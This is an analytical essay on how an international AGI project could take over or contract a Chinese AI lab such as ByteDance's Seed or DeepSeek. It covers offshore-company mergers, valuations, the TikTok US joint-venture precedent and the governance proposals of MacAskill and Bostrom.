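An international project could buy the lab's offshore company, take the Chinese business without the offshore company, hire the lab as a contractor, or give the shareholders a stake in the project. No government has tried any of these four routes with an AI lab, so most of what follows is inference. The nearest precedent is the joint venture that took over part of TikTok's American business in January 2026.

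### What a project would want

Researchers matter most, but nobody can hand them over like property. The Chinese state can tell their employer to lend them out, a founder they trust can persuade them, and foreign governments can offer visas, but unwilling researchers can still quit. Wu Yonghui, a well-known AI researcher, left Google for ByteDance in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026), and could probably move again.

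Model weights, code and training data are files, so anyone with access can copy them. In a typical structure, the weights and code belong to the foreign-owned subsidiary. Its managers work in China and would find it hard to refuse a government order. Sending the files abroad would probably need Beijing's permission.

ByteDance has reportedly bought more AI chips than any other Chinese firm. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. An international project could use the company's machines in China over a network, so they wouldn't have to be moved. Beijing or the lab's managers could arrange this without any shareholder's involvement.

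The rights to the technology are harder to hand over. A project with a copy of the weights may still have no right to use them in Germany or Japan, where the lab might have patents or sue over trade secrets. The company that owns the rights has to license them or sign them over. Its legal representative can do this if it is the subsidiary in China, but if it is a company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands, the project needs its directors to agree. Foreign governments could also solve the problem by giving the project immunity from lawsuits, as they often do for international organisations.

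### Computers and companies outside China

Beijing's orders are less effective over the staff, companies and computers a lab uses abroad. ByteDance's AI lab, Seed, is recruiting safety researchers in San Jose, California, as well as in Beijing and Shanghai, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. TikTok's foreign companies belong to the Cayman parent through a separate branch of the group, so the state wouldn't own them even if it seized every Chinese company in the group. A lab may also rent computers from a foreign cloud company, for instance to use chips it can't buy at home.

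An overseas subsidiary's owner appoints the directors who run it. The chain of owners ends at the offshore holding company, so that company's board has final control. Beijing could put pressure on board members who live in China, and it got Meta to give up Manus even though Manus was in Singapore. But if a data centre's local directors refused to cooperate and their own government backed them, Beijing could do little. It would have even less control over rented computers, because the cloud company could end the contract.

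Foreign governments matter more here than shareholders do. The US government could stop the San Jose researchers from sharing their work with a project it opposed, or encourage them to join one it belonged to. A project that included more of the relevant countries would need the offshore board less.

The four routes compare as follows:

| Route | Whose consent | Who is paid | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
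| Buy the offshore company | The founder, enough other shareholders, Beijing | All shareholders who sell | The price; investors' vetoes; staff who leave with their money |
| Take the Chinese business | Beijing and the local managers | Whoever Beijing or the project chooses | Staff leave; assets abroad stay behind; owners sue |
| Hire the lab | The lab's management and Beijing | The lab, and through it the shareholders | The project depends on a company it does not control |
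| Offer a stake in the project | The project's members and the shareholders who accept | Shareholders, in project shares | No agreed value; shares that are hard to sell |

### Buying the offshore company

Cayman law lets a buyer acquire a whole company through a merger. The board must propose it, and shareholders with at least two thirds of the votes cast must approve it, unless the company's articles require a larger majority. Outvoted shareholders can't stop the merger, but they can generally ask a Cayman court to set a fair price for their shares.

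At ByteDance, Zhang Yiming reportedly has more than half of the votes, so no merger could pass if Zhang opposed it. Zhang might still need other shareholders' votes to reach the two thirds required to pass one. Suppose Zhang has 55% of the votes, and the rest are divided in proportion to shares between the outside investors, who own 60% of the company, and the employees, who own 20%. The employees would then have 11.25% of the votes. Together with Zhang's, that makes 66.25%, just short of two thirds, so Zhang would also need some of the investors' votes. If Zhang had 56%, the employees' votes would be enough.

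This calculation assumes that everyone votes, that the employees' shares carry votes, and that Zhang holds all of the founders' 20%. It also leaves out any vetoes in ByteDance's private shareholder agreements.

The other method is a *scheme of arrangement*, a deal that binds all shareholders once enough of them vote for it and a court approves it. Mondaq describes schemes and mergers as established ways to unwind VIE structures. A scheme needs the support of 75% of the shares voted, measured by value, so a founder's extra votes don't help. Shareholders whose rights differ too much vote in separate classes. SIG's estimated 15% of ByteDance would be a quarter of a class of all the outside investors. If any other investor in that class didn't vote, SIG would hold more than 25% of the shares voted and could block the scheme alone.

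The buyer would also need Beijing's approval, since the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus could stop this one. After the purchase, it would need Chinese officials to register the new managers. Buying the offshore company therefore requires a large payment and a shareholder vote in addition to the government's cooperation.

The buyer would also get a lot it doesn't want, such as Douyin and an online shopping business. A buyout would also make many employees rich, which might make them less likely to stay.

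### What ByteDance would cost

Buying out ByteDance's outside investors would cost $240 billion at the valuation used in the November 2026 buyback, or $330 billion at the $550 billion valuation that Caixin Global reported in March. At the lower valuation, the founders and employees would be due another $160 billion unless they kept their shares. A buyer would probably also have to offer a premium.

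The cost is much lower if only the AI unit moves, but the unit's value is not public. ByteDance pays some of its AI staff in "Doubao shares", virtual shares linked to Seed. With these shares, the rest of the company's results don't dilute the staff's returns, according to Jiemian's *ByteDance AI staff can opt to receive bonuses in "Doubao shares"*. ByteDance raised the price of Doubao shares from $13.08 in April to $17.02 in the summer of 2026, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*.

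The 300 million tracking shares that ByteDance plans to offer its AI staff are probably of the same kind. At $17.02 each, they would be worth $5.1 billion. The total number of shares in the unit is unknown, so the table shows results for three assumptions about what fraction of the unit the 300 million represent.

| What moves | Value | Outside investors' 60% | SIG's 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ByteDance, at the November buyback price | $400 billion | $240 billion | $60 billion |
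| All of ByteDance, at the March valuation | $550 billion | $330 billion | $82.5 billion |
| AI unit, if the 300 million shares are 5% of it | $102 billion | $61.3 billion | $15.3 billion |
| AI unit, if they are 10% | $51 billion | $30.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
| AI unit, if they are 20% | $25.5 billion | $15.3 billion | $3.8 billion |

The lowest value looks too low, because it is hardly more than ByteDance planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. But the computers may belong to another part of the group.

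A project that bought the AI unit would pay ByteDance the full price, $51 billion in the middle case. The investors' 60% share of that money is indirect, and they would receive it only if ByteDance paid it out. Cayman law does not require a shareholder vote on a sale of assets, so the board could approve the sale without them unless the company's articles or the investors' agreements require otherwise.

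The most useful number for a government may be the $5.1 billion, which is roughly what the project would have to offer the AI staff, in cash or its own shares, to replace what ByteDance has promised them. That is about 2% of the cost of buying out the investors, and it would go to the people the project needs.

DeepSeek has almost no foreign shareholders to pay. At its autumn valuation of about $90 billion, Tencent's 1.65% would be worth about $1.5 billion. Prosus's indirect interest through Tencent would be worth less than $400 million and give it no claim of its own on DeepSeek. Buying DeepSeek would still be expensive for the project, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns an estimated two thirds of the company. That stake is worth about $60 billion, as much as SIG's whole stake in ByteDance. But Liang lives in China, and Beijing could settle the price with him alone.

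### Taking the business and leaving the offshore company

Beijing could also move the lab into a new Chinese company without the shareholders' consent. The new company would hire the staff, take over the computers and get the weights and code from the foreign-owned subsidiary, whose legal representative could sign all the transfers in China. Regulators would give the new company the licences. Alibaba's managers removed Alipay from their group in a similar way.

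This route doesn't need the shareholders' consent, and they would be paid only if Beijing or the project decided to pay them. They would keep their shares in the offshore company, but the shares would be nearly worthless if that company had owned little besides the lab. ByteDance's shareholders would still keep most of TikTok's business outside China.

Legal trouble would start when Beijing shared the lab with other countries. If the new company sent the weights to a data centre in Japan, ByteDance's Cayman parent could sue there, arguing that the project was using stolen trade secrets. A Japanese court might decline to judge what the Chinese state had done in China, but it might still rule on the use of the files in Japan. Cautious governments would probably want to settle the owners' claims before they let the project use the model.

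The members could solve this problem without the shareholders' agreement by giving the project immunity in its founding treaty and perhaps adding a lump-sum settlement. Negotiating these terms and passing them into law would take time, so paying the owners for a licence might be quicker.

Beijing may well steer its labs long before it seizes any, as the Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicted in mid-2026. The state can already influence them through licences, data rules, procurement, access to computing power and informal instructions. It also has reason to hold back, because the labs depend on young engineers, open research and commercial customers, and a blunt takeover could drive the best researchers away.

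The essay describes five situations in which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- An indispensable lab resists guidance.
- A model causes a serious accident or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- The United States makes a dangerous breakthrough while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over computing power, for example because labs use offshore clusters or "foreign capital structures" in ways it finds unacceptable.

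Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, mandatory government access and partnerships with state firms to come before expropriation.

The events of 2026 fit this forecast. Beijing got several labs to change their ownership or their investors, and is not known to have seized any. But steering works better for Beijing's own purposes than for an international project. An informal instruction may be enough to make ByteDance lend researchers to a Chinese programme, but Washington or Tokyo would want written commitments they could enforce, which a contract with the lab could provide.

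### Hiring the lab

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively proposes a project that would work through contracts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which many governments jointly built a satellite network. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise manage.

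The lab's owners would keep their shares, so no one would have to value the lab or buy them out. They would profit if the contract made money. ByteDance's management could probably sign such a contract as ordinary business, although a very large one might trigger any veto rights the investors have. Any transfer of technology abroad would need Beijing's approval.

The main risk is that the project would depend on a company it doesn't control. A contractor could raise its price later, put its best people on its own products, or withdraw. The project could protect itself by keeping the weights and hiring at least two labs, and Beijing could pressure a Chinese contractor that caused trouble. American investors would probably welcome the income, but Washington would have to accept their profiting from a Chinese lab's work.

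MacAskill's plan would need changes before a Chinese lab could take part. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that matter for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder, so China could only join later. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if technically feasible, and the project's data centres would be on the founders' territory, half of them in the United States. A Chinese contractor would therefore help to build a model that Beijing could not unlock. Beijing would presumably demand a founder's rights before letting a lab take part.

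The plan could still hurt shareholders, because members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. A lab with a contract would be paid for its work, but a Chinese lab without one would lose its main activity on its government's orders, and its shareholders would have no vote.

### A stake in the project

The project could also offer the shareholders equity in itself in exchange for their lab. MacAskill's plan would allow this in principle. The United States would get 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and countries that agree to stop training frontier models 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other investors, including companies and individuals, but only countries would vote. However, the plan's draft treaty limits the invitation to companies worth more than $1 trillion, which would exclude ByteDance.

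The 23% would hardly be enough to swap for all of ByteDance. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the whole project were worth that much, the 23% would be worth $230 billion, less than the $240 billion of ByteDance shares that the outside investors own. A swap for the AI unit alone is more realistic. In the middle case, the investors' part of the unit is worth $30.6 billion, or about 3.1% of the project. But the project is meant to sell its shares to pay for computers, and shares exchanged for a lab bring in no cash.

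Each shareholder could decide whether to accept non-voting shares in the project, unless the offer came through a merger or scheme that bound everyone. Some would prefer cash. For example, a fund near the end of its term, like some of General Atlantic's, has little use for shares that may pay no dividend for years. An investor who expected the project to build very powerful AI might find its shares more attractive than ByteDance's, especially if the project had a monopoly.

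A share swap is most useful if Beijing has already taken the business. The shareholders would then choose between a long lawsuit and project shares, and the project could require them to drop their claims to get the shares.

### TikTok's American joint venture

The TikTok deal combined a sale, a licence and a stake for the old investors. A 2024 American law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States or face a ban. On 22 January 2026 a joint venture took over protecting American users' data, moderating content and retraining the recommendation algorithm.

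ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture and affiliates of its existing investors got 30.1%, according to a staff memo reported in *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV* (Lv, 2025). New investors got the other 50%, including 15% each for the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state-owned investment firm MGX. The venture's press release, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists affiliates of SIG, General Atlantic and the investment firm Dragoneer among the owners.

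ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture and kept the intellectual property. It also kept the advertising and e-commerce business, which earns most of the revenue. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the licence fee may reach half of the venture's American profits. The research firm Trivium China (2026) concluded that ByteDance "didn't give up much" if the licence works as described.

Both governments had to approve. In Washington, the president had to declare the deal a "qualified divestiture", meaning that no foreign adversary would control the app and that it would have no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, such as cooperation in running the algorithm. Trump did so in *Executive Order 14352* (White House, 2025). Fortune (2026) points out that a licence for the algorithm is hard to reconcile with the ban on cooperation.

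The order also called for the committee that screens foreign investment to sign an agreement with some of the investors, to align their financial incentives with the terms of the deal. The US government was using the shareholders to help enforce the deal, and the members of an international project could do the same.

Beijing had to approve the export of TikTok's algorithm, because China had put this kind of recommendation technology on its export-control list in 2020, when Trump first threatened to ban the app. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a deputy head of China's internet regulator said the government would review the technology exports and licences involved, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Identity Politics* (2025). An investor quoted there described Beijing's bottom line as a "licensing deal".

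Most of what is known about China's approval of the TikTok deal comes from American officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it in the autumn of 2025 (Net Influencer, *China Approves TikTok U.S. Operations Transfer Deal, Says Treasury Secretary Bessent*). In late December, China's commerce ministry still said only that it hoped for a solution that complied with Chinese law (Li, 2026, *TikTok inks joint venture deal for US operations*). Just before the closing, a White House official confirmed that both governments had signed off (Scripps News, *US and China sign off on TikTok divestment deal*). Chatham House's *Deal reached on TikTok* (2026) noted afterwards that the Chinese government had not commented on the agreement.

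The clearest evidence that the shareholders' consent was not enough without Beijing's comes from an earlier attempt at the TikTok deal. By April 2025, ByteDance, its existing investors, the new investors and the American government had all approved a deal, according to a source in Reuters' *TikTok deal put on hold after China indicated it would reject it*. After Trump announced new tariffs, China indicated that it would refuse, and the deal stopped. A deal with a similar ownership split closed more than nine months later, after Beijing had consented.

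The foreign investors did help, though. SIG and General Atlantic, which both had seats on ByteDance's board, led the discussions with the White House, according to Reuters' *Existing ByteDance investors emerge as front-runners in TikTok deal talks*. Their affiliates also took stakes in the venture, which made it easier to bring ByteDance's own share below the legal limit of 20%. An SIG managing director now sits on the venture's seven-member board. The deal may not have depended on SIG, since Oracle and the others might have found different partners, but nothing suggests that any foreign shareholder obstructed it.

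They had good reasons to cooperate. A ban would have wiped out much of the American business's value, and the deal gave some of them a direct stake in it. Vice President JD Vance valued the new company at about $14 billion, which Gordon calls surprisingly low. At that valuation, the 80.1% that ByteDance gave up was worth $11.2 billion, although Semafor's *China, US sign off on TikTok US spinoff* (2026) says it was unclear how much ByteDance received. A low price hurts ByteDance's shareholders, but those whose affiliates bought into the new company recovered some of the loss. VideoAge International, a trade magazine, cites reports that the investors will also pay the American government about $10 billion.

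If an international project copied these proportions for ByteDance's AI unit, at the middle value of $51 billion, ByteDance would keep a stake worth $10.2 billion, affiliates of its investors would hold $15.4 billion, and the member governments would hold $25.5 billion. The governments would get half of a frontier lab for about a tenth of the cost of buying out ByteDance's investors, and the foreign shareholders would put money in instead of being paid.

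TikTok was easier to split than an AI lab would be, because a recommendation algorithm can run on a licence for some time. Even so, the Internet Governance Project wondered whether the venture could maintain its service without help from ByteDance's engineers. A licensed AI model would fall behind its competitors within months. Beijing could accept the TikTok licence partly because China kept the team that improves the algorithm. An international project would want the team too, so Beijing would have to give up much more.

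### Would wide foreign ownership protect a lab?

MacAskill and the TikTok buyers both seek shareholders' cooperation. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, wants shareholders to make it hard for the host government to expropriate an AI company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and that people and governments all over the world buy their shares. Foreigners would share in the profits and have some votes. Bostrom prefers this to an international project because it uses existing company law and could start at once.

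Powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to defend the company. Multinationals in risky countries may bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason. The company could also protect itself by placing its intellectual property in overseas holding companies and spreading its data centres over several countries. Bostrom also suggests remote kill switches, which would let a large enough group of countries halt the data centres if the host country broke its promises.

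Bostrom writes mainly about an American company but says the model could work in any capable country. ByteDance already looks a little like it, with majority foreign ownership, a Cayman parent and some assets abroad. But the argument is weak for ByteDance's foreign investors, mainly because their influence is in Washington, where SIG and General Atlantic could get a hearing at the White House over TikTok. A decision to hand over Doubao's developers would be made in Beijing. The investors with some influence in Beijing are Chinese, such as the state funds and state-owned telecoms operators behind DeepSeek, and they are unlikely to resist a handover that the leadership wants.

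Foreign investors' lack of votes matters less, because they can lobby or sue without a majority if they have enough money at stake, and SIG has $60 billion. But Bostrom also wants foreign owners to have a say in how the company develops AI. If Zhang had 55% of the votes, SIG would have about 8%, so it could make its views heard but would seldom decide the outcome.

The contested contracts are a bigger problem for Bostrom's argument. It assumes well-established property rights, so that seizing one company would frighten the owners of others. With a VIE, the government can deny that it has taken any property. The argument fits the foreign-owned subsidiary and Moonshot after its onshoring better, at least in that their owners have clear title.

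A Cayman parent also gives a lab little protection overseas. Bostrom's holding companies protect a firm because they own something valuable out of the host government's reach, but a typical Cayman parent owns little except shares in other companies. ByteDance could change this by moving its weights and patents to Singapore, which would give its shareholders far more to bargain with. But Beijing would have to approve the export of the technology, and the move might itself provoke expropriation, since The Cairo Review lists offshore computing and foreign capital among the things that could provoke a harder response.
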